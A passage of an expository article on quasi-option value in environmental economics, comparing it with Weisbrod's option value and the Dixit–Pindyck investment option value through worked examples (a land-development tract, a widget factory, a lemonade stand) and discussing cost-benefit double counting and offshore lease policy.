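Ben's option value falls from 1.3 to zero if he becomes risk-neutral, but the planner has a quasi-option value of 18 despite being risk-neutral. If the biologists cancel their study, that 18 becomes zero, because there is nothing to learn before the second decision. Ben's 1.3 doesn't depend on a second decision, because he values the guarantee even if the park's future is settled once, before anybody knows whether he will fall ill, and never reconsidered. Ada's option value is negative, which quasi-option value can't be when the news arrives whether or not anyone develops the land.

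Zhao's *Real Options and Environmental Economics* presents the two concepts as rival interpretations of Weisbrod's park. Someone who may visit in the future might pay to reduce a risk or to keep the freedom to respond to new information. Weisbrod's example allows both readings, which helps explain why the two concepts were so hard to distinguish.

### How risk aversion changes quasi-option value

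Fisher pointed out that the planner's benefits can be measured in money or in utility. The result doesn't require risk aversion, since it holds when benefits are measured in money, and measuring them in utility covers the case where the planner is risk averse.

Suppose the planner has log utility and wealth of 100. As before, developing the land in the second period brings a gain of 40 or a loss of 60. To compare with the earlier figures, we can convert each plan into its *certainty equivalent*, the guaranteed sum the planner would find just as good.

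With a 0.7 chance of the good future, a planner who waits and learns ends up with 140 if the news is good and 100 if it is bad. The certainty equivalent is 140^0.7 × 100^0.3 = 126.6, a gain of 26.6. A planner who postpones without learning could develop and end up with 140 or 40, but the certainty equivalent of that gamble is 96.1, so they would leave the land alone, keep their 100 and gain nothing. The quasi-option value is therefore 26.6, compared with 18 for a risk-neutral planner.

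When the chance is 0.5, neither planner would develop the land without learning more. Learning gives each an even chance of gaining 40, which is worth 20 to the risk-neutral planner and 18.3 to the risk-averse one.

| Chance of the good future | QOV, risk-neutral | QOV, log utility, wealth 1,000 | QOV, log utility, wealth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 19.8 | 18.3 |
| 0.7 | 18 | 18.9 | 26.6 |
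| 0.9 | 6 | 6.4 | 11.9 |

Risk aversion reduces the value of waiting with learning, because the gain is still uncertain. It also reduces the value of postponing without learning if the planner would have developed the land in ignorance. When the chance is 0.7 or 0.9, it reduces the second value more, so the difference between the two widens. When the chance is 0.5, postponing without learning was already worth nothing, so only the first value falls. The middle column shows that the effect nearly vanishes when the planner is rich compared with the stakes.

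The quasi-option value is still never negative, because a risk-averse planner can always ignore the news. But risk aversion can change how strongly the planner prefers to wait. Suppose developing the land now also brings an immediate 10, and the whole amount adds to the planner's wealth. When the chance is 0.7, the certainty equivalent of developing now is a gain of 7.9. Waiting with learning is better by 18.7, compared with 8 for the risk-neutral planner.

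### Does the prospect of learning make people more cautious?

Quasi-option value concerns a planner who waits. Someone who can choose *how much* to do today also has to decide whether expecting better information is a reason to do less, and risk aversion can reverse the answer.

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, compared people who start with the same beliefs but expect information of different quality. One source of information is better than another, in Epstein's sense, if nobody would ever be worse off using it instead. As in the land example, better information can raise the value of waiting but not that of an irreversible step. So when the choice is all or nothing, a person who would wait when expecting poor information will also wait when expecting good information, whatever their attitude to risk.

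Epstein found the same pattern in some problems where the choice is how much to do. A planner deciding how much of a tract of farmland to pave for highways, which can't be turned back into farms, should pave less if better information is coming. Likewise, a manufacturer who can order machines early at a low price or later at a higher one should place a smaller early order.

Saving turned out differently. In Epstein's model, a person divides their wealth between three periods. Spending is irreversible in the sense that it limits what they can do later. The return on their first investment is certain, but the return on their second isn't, and they may get news about it before deciding how much to invest. It seems natural that someone who expects useful news would save more to act on it.

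Whether better information leads people to save more depends on their *relative risk aversion*, the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when a person's spending rises by 1 percent. Epstein considered people whose relative risk aversion is constant, and found that better information leads them to save more if it is below 1 and less if it is above 1. Better information makes no difference to saving if relative risk aversion is exactly 1, as it is for log utility.

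For instance, take a person with wealth of 100 who doesn't discount the future. The first investment returns what they put in, and the second is equally likely to return four times the money or a quarter of it. Epstein's formulas give these amounts saved in the first period:

| Relative risk aversion | Saved if no news is coming | Saved if they will learn the return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.9 | 73.8 |
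| 1 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 2 | 71.1 | 70.3 |

Expecting news gives a person a reason to save, because it makes having money available later more useful. But the person will also manage their money better with the news, so they can worry less about the future and spend more now. When risk aversion is high, the second effect is larger.

According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the prospect of learning favours the more flexible choice if flexibility makes information more valuable. The savings example is consistent with this. With log utility, news about the return is worth nothing, because the person would invest the same share of their savings regardless. With a relative risk aversion of 2, the news has some value, but that value, measured in utility, falls as the person saves more, because a large reserve already protects them against a bad return. Similarly, in the forest example,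 news was worth less to a planner who had left every tree standing.

### A substance that may be harmful

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, applied the same question to the *precautionary principle*, asking when the prospect of better science justifies cutting back sooner. The principle appears in several environmental treaties. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, it says that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

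In Gollier and colleagues' model, society consumes a good in two periods, and part of the first period's consumption stays in the environment, as carbon dioxide does. In the second period, the accumulated total does damage in proportion to its size. Nobody knows at first how much damage each unit will do, but researchers will report on this before the second period. Gollier and colleagues compared two societies that start with the same beliefs, one that expects the research to be informative and one that doesn't.

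They found the same conflict as in the savings problem. Better research will let society choose its later consumption more efficiently, which makes it richer in the future and so more willing to consume now. They called this the wealth effect. But society will also react more sharply to what it learns, so its future consumption is harder to predict today, which is a reason to consume less now. They called this the precautionary effect.

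The size of the wealth effect depends on *absolute risk aversion*, A = −v″/v′, where v is the utility of consumption in the second period. The size of the precautionary effect depends on *absolute prudence*, P = −v‴/v″, which measures how strongly a person saves to protect themselves against future risk. Better information reduces consumption today only if

P ≥ 2A

A person with constant relative risk aversion γ has A = γ/c and P = (γ + 1)/c at consumption c. The condition P ≥ 2A becomes γ + 1 ≥ 2γ, which holds only if γ is at most 1. Epstein found the same threshold for savers.

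Risk aversion is therefore not enough to justify consuming less now, and neither is prudence. Estimates of relative risk aversion that Gollier and colleagues cite run from 0.1 to 100, and economists need a figure of about 30 to explain why shares have earned so much more than safe bonds. If relative risk aversion is that high, a society that expects to learn more about the damage should consume more of the substance now.

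P ≥ 2A guarantees caution if the risk is small, if the damage can take only two values, or if the utility function belongs to a family that includes the logarithm and constant relative risk aversion. For any other utility function, though, Gollier and colleagues proved that better information leads to more consumption under some combination of risk and research, and to less under another.

None of this involves irreversibility in the strict sense, since society can still offset its earlier consumption by consuming less later. Gollier and colleagues then added the constraint that society can't remove the substance faster than it decays naturally. This adds the effect that Arrow, Fisher and Henry had identified, which favours consuming less today. In the cases where P ≥ 2A is a sufficient condition, both effects favour consuming less today when it holds.

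In their simulations with γ = 0.5, going from no information to the most informative research they considered cut today's consumption from 10 to 4 without the constraint, and to less than 2 with it. With γ = 1, learning had no effect unless the research was informative enough for the constraint to matter. With γ = 2, the two effects opposed each other, so slightly better research lowered consumption at some levels of information and raised it at others.

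Many climate models of the 1990s assumed log utility and had no such constraint. Gollier and colleagues suggest that this may be why Nordhaus and others found that the prospect of learning hardly affected how much carbon dioxide to cut, a finding that supported modest cuts. But they also point to Kolstad's 1996 model, in which society can't easily undo its spending on pollution control, so the prospect of learning is a reason to cut emissions less now.

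## Is it the same as the option value of investment theory?

Quasi-option value and the Dixit–Pindyck option value are different quantities, although they are sometimes equal. They differ in what they compare, and neither requires risk aversion. Quasi-option value is what someone who waits gains by learning. The Dixit–Pindyck value is what someone gains by being able to wait, rather than having to choose now or never.

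### The widget factory

In Dixit and Pindyck's example, a factory costs 1,600 to build and then makes one widget a year forever, at no further cost. A widget sells for 200 this year. Next year the price will rise to 300 or fall to 100, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10 percent, so an income of 1 a year forever, starting next year, is worth 10 today.

A firm that builds today pays 1,600, sells a widget for 200, and then expects to earn an average of 200 a year, which is worth 2,000, so its expected gain is 600. A firm that waits a year will know the new price. If the price is 300, the factory brings in 300 immediately and later income worth 3,000, so the firm gains 1,700 after costs. If the price is 100, the factory would bring in only 1,100, so the firm won't build. Waiting therefore gives the firm an even chance of gaining 1,700 next year, which is worth 773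 today.

| Plan | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Going now, V(1) | −1,600 + 200 + 2,000 | 600 |
| Never, Vn(0) | nothing gained or lost | 0 |
| Postponing without learning, Vp(0) | (−1,600 + 200 + 2,000) / 1.1 | 545 |
| Waiting with learning, Vl(0) | 0.5 × (−1,600 + 300 + 3,000) / 1.1 | 773 |

With these figures, the Dixit–Pindyck value is:

Dixit–Pindyck value = max{V(1), Vl(0)} − max{V(1), Vn(0)} = 773 − 600 = 173

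The quasi-option value is:

QOV = Vl(0) − Vp(0) = 227

The same factory therefore has an "option value" of 173 or 227, depending on which literature's definition the analyst uses. (Subtracting the rounded figures in the table would give 228 instead of 227.)

The difference of 55 is the cost of a year's delay to a firm that learns nothing. The firm loses this year's sale of 200 but keeps its 1,600 for another year, which is worth 145. Quasi-option value leaves this cost out because the firm bears it under both plans being compared. The Dixit–Pindyck value includes it because its baseline is building today. The 227 is also the expected loss that the news lets the firm avoid, as in the land example. There is a one-half chance that the price falls, in which case a factory built next year would lose 500, which is worth 455 today.

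A third number, 773, has a similar name because it is the value of the firm's *option to invest*. The *intrinsic value* of a call option is what its owner would gain by using it immediately, here 600, and its *time value* is the rest, here 173. As *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) points out, the Dixit–Pindyck value is the time value of the firm's option. Quasi-option value corresponds to something more exotic, the smaller of a call, here worth 773, and a put (the right to sell at a fixed price), here worth 227. Traders have a contract like this, in which the seller decides whether the buyer gets a call or a put.

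Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, uses a factory half this size to show that the option's value doesn't depend on anyone's attitude to risk. The same argument applies to the larger factory. Next year the right to build will be worth 1,700 if the price rises and nothing if it falls. Suppose the firm borrows 8.5 widgets today, sells them for 1,700, and buys them back next year to return them. They will cost 2,550 if the price rises and 850 if it falls. Counting the right to build, the firm is down 850 in both cases. Because the price of widgets will not rise on average, the lender will also want 10 percent interest on the 1,700, so the firm pays another 170.

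The firm has therefore turned its right to build into 1,700 in cash today and a certain debt of 1,020 next year. The debt is equivalent to owing 927 today, so the right must be worth 1,700 − 927 = 773. The calculation includes no risk premium because the combined position has no risk.

Pindyck also considers a firm that insures itself against price changes by selling future widgets at a price fixed today. The income from a factory built now would then be free of risk, but building now would still be worth only 600, and the firm should still wait. Waiting is worthwhile because it lets the firm avoid building a factory that loses money, which insurance doesn't do.

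### The claim that they are equivalent

Fisher had a practical reason for wanting the two values to be the same. If they were, environmental economists would have a "license" to use investment theorists' large body of results, which was borrowed in part from the pricing of financial options. The 1997 paper appeared in a journal in 2000.

Fisher began by rewriting the Dixit–Pindyck value for a planner with a tract of land. In the factory example, a firm that doesn't build now gets zero. Fisher observed that undeveloped land may have benefits of its own, and that a planner who leaves it alone today could still develop it later. He therefore replaced the zero with the value of postponing without learning, which gave

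max{V(1), Vl(0)} − max{V(1), Vp(0)}

Fisher then cancelled the terms that appeared in both halves of this expression, including V(1). What remained was Vl(0) − Vp(0), the quasi-option value.

But a term that appears in two max brackets doesn't necessarily cancel. With the factory's numbers, the expression is max{600, 773} − max{600, 545} = 773 − 600 = 173. Removing the 600 from both brackets gives 773 − 545 = 227, which is wrong because 600 is the larger number in the second bracket.

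Replacing zero with Vp(0) also matters. Before the cancellation, Fisher's expression was the ordinary value of information, which Fisher and Hanemann had distinguished from quasi-option value in 1989. Correct algebra would therefore have shown what Fisher already knew, that quasi-option value sometimes differs from the value of information, and would not have involved the Dixit–Pindyck value.

Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, which a journal published in 2005, pointed out the flaws in the proof. They also showed how the two values are related in cases like the factory:

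Dixit–Pindyck value = QOV + pure postponement value

The *pure postponement value* is Vp(0) − V(1), the gain from acting later instead of now without learning anything. For the factory it is −55, and adding it to the quasi-option value of 227 gives the Dixit–Pindyck option value of 173, after rounding. Mensink and Requate noted that a quantity that can be negative is not an option value, since the holder of an option never has to use it.

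Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, partly defended Fisher. They argued that each side had considered only one kind of case. Mensink and Requate assumed that someone who expected no news would go ahead now, as the firm would. They suggested that Fisher had tacitly assumed such a person would postpone. In that case Vp(0) is the larger number in the second bracket, V(1) is irrelevant to both, and the cancelling causes no error.

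The land example from earlier includes such a case, when the immediate payoff from development is −5. Developing now is then worth 5, postponing without learning 10, and waiting with learning 28. Fisher's expression gives 28 − 10 = 18, which is the quasi-option value. Dixit and Pindyck instead compare waiting with the better of developing now and never developing, which is worth 5, so their value is 28 − 5 = 23. The defence therefore works only if one also accepts Fisher's change of baseline. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt state this condition in their analysis but omit it from their concluding remarks, where they treat the two values as equivalent whenever one would postpone without learning.

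Fisher answered Mensink and Requate in a single page, printed directly after their article. According to the 2015 finance paper, he conceded that the values are equal only in special cases. Coggins and Ramezani had also merged the two values, in a 1998 article presented as a new approach to quasi-option value. *A comment on "An arbitrage-free approach to quasi-option value"* found that they had characterised Dixit and Pindyck's value and confirmed classic results about it. In their survey chapter, *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, Mäler and Fisher discuss quasi-option value in one part and, in another, what they call a "somewhat different approach", following Dixit and Pindyck.

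### The general relation

Mensink and Requate's sum is right only if waiting with learning is the best plan and going ahead now is better than never going ahead. Traeger's *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (2014) gives a relation that holds in every case.

The quasi-option value and the simple option value add up to Vl(0) − Vn(0), which is how much better waiting with learning is than never going. The Dixit–Pindyck value is the amount by which waiting beats the better of going now and never going, or zero if it doesn't beat them. Traeger writes the relation with separate correction terms, but it comes to this:

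Dixit–Pindyck value = max{0, QOV + SOV − max{NPV, 0}}

For the factory, this is 227 + 545 − 600, or 173 before rounding. The land example shows what happens elsewhere:

| Immediate payoff | NPV | QOV | SOV | QOV + pure postponement value | Dixit–Pindyck value | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −10 | 18 | 10 | 38 | 28 | Wait |
| −5 | 5 | 18 | 10 | 23 | 23 | Wait |
| 10 | 20 | 18 | 10 | 8 | 8 | Wait |
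| 25 | 35 | 18 | 10 | −7 | 0 | Go now |

As the immediate payoff rises, the quasi-option value stays at 18 while the Dixit–Pindyck value falls from 28 to zero, so the Dixit–Pindyck value can be larger or smaller than the quasi-option value. A planner who knows one can't work out the other without the NPV and the simple option value.

Mensink and Requate's sum is wrong at both ends of the table. When the immediate payoff is −20, the sum of 38 includes a loss of 10 that the planner could avoid without waiting for news, by never developing the land. Traeger leaves out this loss because the Dixit–Pindyck value covers only the "collectible" part of the gain from waiting. When the payoff is 25, waiting is worse than developing now by 7, but the planner doesn't have to wait, so the option to wait is worth zero rather than a negative amount.

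The 2015 finance paper says Hanemann was wrong that quasi-option value is never less than the value of information. It argues that the Dixit–Pindyck value can exceed quasi-option value, as 23 exceeds 18 in the second row. But this treats the Dixit–Pindyck value as the value of information. The value of information in this row is 28 − 10 = 18, the same as quasi-option value, so Hanemann's inequality still holds.

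### Two rules for the same decision

Traeger turned each concept into a decision rule. The quasi-option value rule, given above, is to go ahead now only if NPV > QOV + SOV. The other rule is to wait if the Dixit–Pindyck value is positive and to use the ordinary NPV rule if it is zero.

Changing the cost of the factory shows the rules at work:

| Cost | Going now | Postponing without learning | Waiting with learning | QOV | Dixit–Pindyck value | Best plan |
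|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 1,000 | 909 | 955 | 45 | 0 | Build now |
| 1,600 | 600 | 545 | 773 | 227 | 173 | Wait |
| 2,000 | 200 | 182 | 591 | 409 | 391 | Wait |
| 2,200 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 | 500 | Wait |
| 2,500 | −300 | 0 | 364 | 364 | 364 | Wait |
| 3,500 | −1,300 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Never build |

The two rules always agree, but a Dixit–Pindyck value of zero can mean either that the firm should invest now or that it shouldn't invest at all. At a cost of 1,200, the factory is so profitable that the firm shouldn't delay. At 3,500, it would lose money even if widgets sold for 300. The value of being able to wait is zero in both cases, so the firm needs the NPV to tell them apart.

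Traeger also warns that Mensink and Requate use "NPV" for the larger of two values, that of going ahead now and that of never going ahead. On that definition, a valley that is worth something in its natural state has a positive "NPV" however bad the dam is. This causes no problem in their article, which has no decision rules, but putting their figure into Traeger's decision rules would give the wrong answer.

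In the table, the quasi-option value and the Dixit–Pindyck option value coincide at a cost of 2,200, where the NPV and the simple option value are both zero. The firm is indifferent between building now and never building, and a delay without news wouldn't help. It can gain only information by waiting, so both of these option values are 500. In Traeger's example, a project costs 1 and returns 2 or nothing with equal probability. Its NPV and simple option value are zero, and if a gain next period is worth 90 percent of the same gain today, the quasi-option value and the Dixit–Pindyck option value are both 0.45.

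They remain equal at 2,500, where building now and postponing without news would both lose money. They coincide whenever the simple option value is zero and the NPV is not positive. They also coincide if delay is free, because the NPV and the simple option value then cancel out. For instance, if the immediate payoff from the land were zero, going now and postponing without learning would both be worth 10, and both option values would be 18. According to the 2015 finance paper, free delay is rare in practice because investing late usually means giving up benefits that can't be recovered.

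### When news keeps arriving

The factory's price changes once and then stays fixed. Real prices keep changing, so the question becomes how valuable a project must look before investing is worth giving up the chance to learn more. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) studied the best time to begin an irreversible project whose benefits and cost both vary over time. Pindyck analyzes a version where only the benefits vary.

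Suppose a firm can pay a fixed cost I at any time, with no deadline, for a project now worth V. This value moves randomly, and its *volatility*, σ, is the annual standard deviation of its percentage changes. The risk-free interest rate is r. The *payout rate*, δ, is the income the finished project yields each year as a fraction of its value. Pindyck compares it to the rent from an apartment building. Someone with only the right to put up the building gains if its value rises but collects no rent, so δ measures the cost of waiting.

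Let F(V) be the value of the right to invest. A hedging argument like the one with the borrowed widgets shows that F must satisfy

½σ²V²F″ + (r − δ)VF′ − rF = 0

Three conditions pin down the solution. The right is worthless if the project is worthless, so F(0) = 0. At the threshold V\*, where the firm should invest, the right is worth exactly what the firm gets by using it, so F(V\*) = V\* − I. Finally, the two must meet smoothly there, with F′(V\*) = 1, because otherwise the firm could do better by investing at a slightly different value. The result is

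V\* = I × β / (β − 1)

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}

With interest and payout rates of 4 percent and a volatility of 20 percent, r − δ is zero and 2r/σ² is 2. That makes β = ½ + √2.25 = 2, and V\* = 2I. The firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost.

If investing costs 100, the right to invest is worth V²/400 while the project's value V is below the threshold of 200. When V is 100, the NPV of investing is zero and the right is worth 25. When V is 150, investing would bring a profit of 50, but the right is worth 56.25, so the firm should still wait. When V reaches 200, the NPV and the right are both worth 100. The Dixit–Pindyck value is the value of the right minus the NPV of investing now, so it falls from 25 to 6.25 and then to zero.

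Higher volatility raises the threshold. With the two rates still at 4 percent, the formula gives:

| Volatility | Project value at which to invest, as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.42 |
| 20% | 2.00 |
| 30% | 2.76 |
| 40% | 3.73 |

Pindyck considers 20 or 30 percent conservative for many projects, and stresses that the effect of volatility requires no assumption about attitudes to risk, so it holds even for a risk-neutral firm. In the factory example, suppose that next year's price will be 350 or 50 instead of 300 or 100. The average is still 200, so building now is still worth 600. But waiting is now worth 1,023 instead of 773, because the firm gains more if the price rises and loses nothing extra if it falls, since it won't build.

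Volatility therefore makes the right to invest more valuable while making firms slower to use it. Pindyck thinks this may explain a puzzle from the mid-1980s, when oil prices had fallen and become harder to predict. Oil companies paid more than ever for offshore drilling leases while spending less on developing the oil.

A higher payout rate lowers the threshold. At 20 percent volatility, raising the rate from 4 to 8 percent lowers the threshold from 2 to 1.39 times the cost. If the rate is zero, the firm loses nothing by waiting and never invests, however valuable the project becomes. Pindyck notes that the payout rate can also represent the arrival of competitors, who reduce the value of a project that a firm has put off. If a rival is about to enter a market with room for only one firm, or if a patent is about to expire, the firm has little time to wait and the ordinary NPV rule is nearly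 right. The threshold of twice the cost therefore depends on a particular set of assumptions, including unlimited time to decide.

Mäler and Fisher apply the same method to conservation, with the example of when, if ever, to cut a stand of old-growth redwoods in northern California that people value for its own sake while it stands.

### Is quasi-option value worth calculating?

*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* concludes that quasi-option value has "only limited use" in applied work, mainly because it can't settle a decision alone. The factory's quasi-option value of 227 is well below its NPV of 600, yet the firm should wait. To get the right answer, an analyst has to add the simple option value of 545. The total, 773, is the value of the firm's option to invest, which the Dixit–Pindyck method calculates directly.

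The paper also objects that quasi-option value doesn't depend on present benefits. If this year's widget sold for 300 instead of 200, with next year's prospects unchanged, building now would be worth 700 and the Dixit–Pindyck value would drop to 73, but the quasi-option value would still be 227. That 227 is the value of an investment the firm isn't considering, in which it receives 1,600 next year and must then buy a widget every year forever. Quasi-option value also needs a date by which the news will have arrived, and the apartment building and redwood examples have no such date.

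The complaint about decisions is correct, and Traeger agrees that the Dixit–Pindyck value is probably the more straightforward rule. The objection to the strange investment is weaker, because that investment is just the put option described differently, and it has a plain meaning, the expected loss from building in ignorance. The quasi-option value does ignore present benefits, but this isn't a defect, because it lets Fisher and Hanemann's charge on development work for any immediate payoff. The missing date is a more serious problem. When information keeps arriving indefinitely, there is no single moment of learning on which to base the comparison, and the threshold model handles this case much better.

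Traeger would keep quasi-option value because, together with the simple option value, it shows why waiting is worthwhile. The Dixit–Pindyck value combines the gain from learning with every other advantage or disadvantage of delay.

Suppose a second factory's widgets will sell for 200 forever, with no uncertainty, and that the factory costs 1,600 to build today but will cost 1,350 next year. Building now is worth 600. Building next year is worth (2,200 − 1,350) / 1.1, which is 773. The Dixit–Pindyck value is 173, the same as before, but the quasi-option value is zero because there is nothing to learn.

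Both firms should wait, but for different reasons. If each learned that it would get no news about prices before next year's decision, the owner of the original factory should build immediately, because waiting without learning is worth only 545, while the owner of the second should still wait.

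## Can quasi-option value be added to a cost-benefit sum?

Quasi-option value usually cannot be added to a cost-benefit sum, because the sum already includes it. This is the case when the analyst calculates the value of waiting on the assumption that the planner will respond to what they learn. Quasi-option value should be added, once, only if the analyst has replaced uncertain results with averages, which leaves it out.

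### What Freeman got right

Fisher and Hanemann's 1985 paper rejected Freeman's claim that quasi-option value can be negative. It accepted his argument, in the same article, that quasi-option value can't be estimated separately because it is an output of a properly structured decision analysis rather than an input to one.

Fisher and Hanemann contrasted quasi-option value with existence value, which is a separate benefit. An analyst who has counted only the benefits to a valley's visitors should add its existence value. In the land example, however, the 28 for waiting with learning already includes quasi-option value, because it is calculated on the assumption that the planner will leave the land alone if the news is bad.

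An analyst who works with averages gets only 10 for waiting. Fisher and Hanemann wrote that cost-benefit analyses commonly use averages, which causes errors whenever the planner can delay a decision until the uncertainty is resolved. They kept quasi-option value as the correction for such sums. Here it adds 18, which raises the value of waiting to 28.

In the land example, quasi-option value is the expected loss from the bad future, so someone who has a finished sum based on averages can correct it without redoing it. In complicated problems the correction is useless, because quasi-option value is Vl(0) − Vp(0), and anyone who knows Vl(0) can compare it directly with V(1).

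### How to tell whether a sum needs it

Quasi-option value should be added only if the sum doesn't already let the later choice depend on what the planner learns. A decision tree or spreadsheet that allows for this has a point where the planner gets bad news and stops. If the planner makes a separate choice for each possible finding, the sum already includes quasi-option value, but if one choice covers every finding, the sum uses averages and leaves it out.

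Computer simulations can hide the difference. If the simulated planner develops the land in every run, whatever the biologists report, the second period is still worth 10, even if the analyst averages thousands of random futures and the treatment of uncertainty looks thorough.

It also matters what the sum compares with going now. Many compare it with never going, and then quasi-option value alone is not enough.

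| What the sum gives as the alternative to going now | Its value in the land example | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting, with a separate choice for each finding | 28 | Nothing |
| Postponing, with one later choice based on averages | 10 | QOV (18) |
| Never going | 0 | QOV (18) and SOV (10) |

The analyst can add the 18 to the value of waiting or subtract it from the value of going now, but not both. Doing both gives 28 for waiting and 2 for going now, a margin of 26 instead of the correct 8.

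Fisher and Hanemann noted that the cost of research belongs in the sum too. If the biologists charge 5, waiting is worth 23 instead of 28.

### Four wrong ledgers

The table shows four ways to get the sum wrong for the same land. The immediate payoff is 10, so going now is worth 20 and waiting with learning is worth 28. The last column gives the immediate payoffs at which each one would lead to the wrong decision.

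| Ledger | Value it gives to waiting | Error | Wrong decision if the immediate payoff is |
|---|---|---|---|
| QOV added to a completed decision tree | 28 + 18 = 46 | +18 | Between 18 and 36 |
| QOV plus the value of the same information | 10 + 18 + 8 = 36 | +8 | Never |
| QOV plus the Dixit–Pindyck value | 10 + 18 + 8 = 36 | +8 | Never |
| QOV compared with NPV, leaving out SOV | 0 + 18 = 18 | −10 | Between 8 and 18 |

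Freeman's point rules out adding QOV to a completed decision tree. The error is easy to make because a correct tree has no line labelled "option value", so a reader may think it was left out. If the immediate payoff is 25, developing now is worth 35 and waiting is worth 28, so the planner should develop. Adding QOV raises the figure for waiting to 46, so the planner waits and loses 7. If the immediate payoff is just under 36, the loss is almost 18.

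A cost-benefit sum that includes both the quasi-option value (18) and the benefit of the biologists' research (8) counts the value of the same findings twice. The two amounts are defined differently, but both measure what those findings are worth.

This ledger never reverses the choice between waiting and going now, because the value of information is positive only when waiting is already better. But it exaggerates the margin. Suppose a company with a right to develop the land demands 12 to hold off until the study is finished. The ledger shows a margin of 16 in favour of waiting, so the planner pays and ends up with 28 − 12 = 16, when going now would have given 20.

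The analyst might instead value the research by asking the question Fisher and Hanemann suggested, which assumes that the land stays undeveloped. The answer is 18, which is the quasi-option value itself. Adding both the research value and the quasi-option value counts the same 18 twice, which brings the total to 46 and again leads to wrong decisions.

An analyst who has read both literatures might add both QOV and the Dixit–Pindyck value to the sum, listing one under environmental benefits and the other under the value of flexibility. The Dixit–Pindyck value of 8 is the amount by which waiting beats going now, and it is positive only because the planner gains 18 by learning. Adding both values therefore counts part of that gain twice. The error can be much larger at a different immediate payoff. If the payoff is −5, the Dixit–Pindyck value is 23, and the sum is 10 + 18 + 23 = 51 for a plan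 worth 28.

Comparing QOV with NPV while leaving out SOV is the only one of the four errors that makes waiting look worse than it is. It is still better than ignoring the prospect of learning. A planner who uses averages and no correction wrongly goes ahead at any payoff between 0 and 18.

### What the guidance says

The OECD's handbook says that quasi-option value is not a component of *total economic value*, the standard framework for listing everything a natural resource is worth to people, and that writers who treat it as one are mistaken. It quotes a textbook by Freeman and colleagues, which calls quasi-option value "a benefit of adopting better decision-making procedures". According to the textbook, a planner who already knows how to make the best sequence of decisions has no reason to calculate it.

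The handbook's formulas are less reliable than its advice. It mentions that some analysts define quasi-option value as the value of waiting minus the value of preserving the land forever. It recommends instead the value of waiting minus the better of developing now and preserving forever, which it describes as more precise. In the land example these definitions give 28 and 8, but Arrow and Fisher's quantity is 18. At an immediate payoff of 25, the recommended formula gives 28 − 35 = −7, the same negative number that misled Freeman in 1984.

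Someone who used the handbook's figure to correct a sum based on averages would value waiting at 10 + 8 = 18, less than the 20 for developing now, and would develop the land by mistake. Under the handbook's decision rule, the planner develops now only if that is worth more than waiting and then choosing the best course, so there is nothing to correct.

Lists of total economic value are more likely to cause mistakes. They usually include direct and indirect uses, existence value, the value of leaving something to future generations, and a line called "option value". That line comes from Weisbrod's idea that people would pay to keep open the possibility of a future visit, but a reader who knows only Arrow and Fisher's concept could easily enter the quasi-option value, 18, there.

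Even Weisbrod's option value is easy to enter wrongly. Ben, who may need the park's air for his lungs, would pay 16.3 in advance to keep the park open. If the list already counts his expected surplus of 15 as a use, the option value line should contain only the remaining 1.3. For Ada, who might like to visit as a treat, the line should contain −1.1.

US regulators have changed how they treat option value. Livermore cites a 1995 rulemaking on wastewater from metal manufacturers, which treated it as a benefit without a dollar figure. By 2004 the Environmental Protection Agency had accepted that option value is not a form of non-use value.

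Survey answers can cause the same double counting, because they may already include a deduction that isn't listed separately. People who expect to learn more about a project may offer less to have it now, because saying yes means giving up the chance to decide later. Zhao and Kling (2009) call the amount they hold back a "commitment cost". The OECD describes a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, where the commitment cost was more than 75 percent of the average amount that people would pay. An analyst who uses such answers as the benefit of acting now, and then subtracts quasi-option value, counts the same lost opportunity twice.

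The correction may also be small compared with other gaps in a cost-benefit sum. In a study of Costa Rican forests described in the handbook, Bulte and colleagues (2002) found that uncertainty about the forests' value justified more conservation, but that this uncertainty mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. According to the handbook, there are too few other studies to say whether this is typical.

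### Drilling for oil at sea

The US Department of the Interior has had to decide how to count the value of delay. Every five years it draws up a schedule of auctions for leases to drill in federal waters. It weighs the expected benefits and costs of opening each area, but it can also leave an area for a later schedule.

Livermore argued in 2013 that the department compared leasing now with never leasing, and so opened areas too early. The article explains the problem with a weekend lemonade stand that costs two friends $45 to set up. Saturday is forecast to be sunny, and they expect to take $7.50. On Sunday they will take $50 if it is sunny, which has a 75 percent chance, or $10 if it rains. Setting up on Friday makes an average profit of $2.50. If they wait until Saturday, when they will know Sunday's weather, they can set up only if Sunday will be sunny. That gives them a 75 percent chance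 of making $5, for an average profit of $3.75.

Livermore would count the value of delay as a cost of opening an area, and says drilling is justified only if its benefits exceed its costs plus the option value given up. This rule works if the option value is the full $3.75, because the $2.50 from setting up the stand on Friday is less than that and the friends would wait. It fails if the analyst uses the Dixit–Pindyck value, which is the $1.25 difference between the two. Subtracting $1.25 from $2.50 still leaves a profit, so the friends would set up the stand on Friday.

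Livermore also proposed raising the minimum price the government accepts for a lease, to reflect the option it gives up. This wouldn't count the option's value twice, as long as officials use the minimum only to check bids and don't also subtract the option's value from them.

Two years later, Livermore represented an Oregon non-profit before the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, in *Center for Sustainable Economy v. Jewell* (2015). The non-profit challenged the schedule for 2012–2017, which had fifteen possible sales, twelve in the Gulf of Mexico and three off Alaska. It argued that the department had to put a dollar figure on what it could learn by waiting, because the law requires officials to quantify costs when they can.

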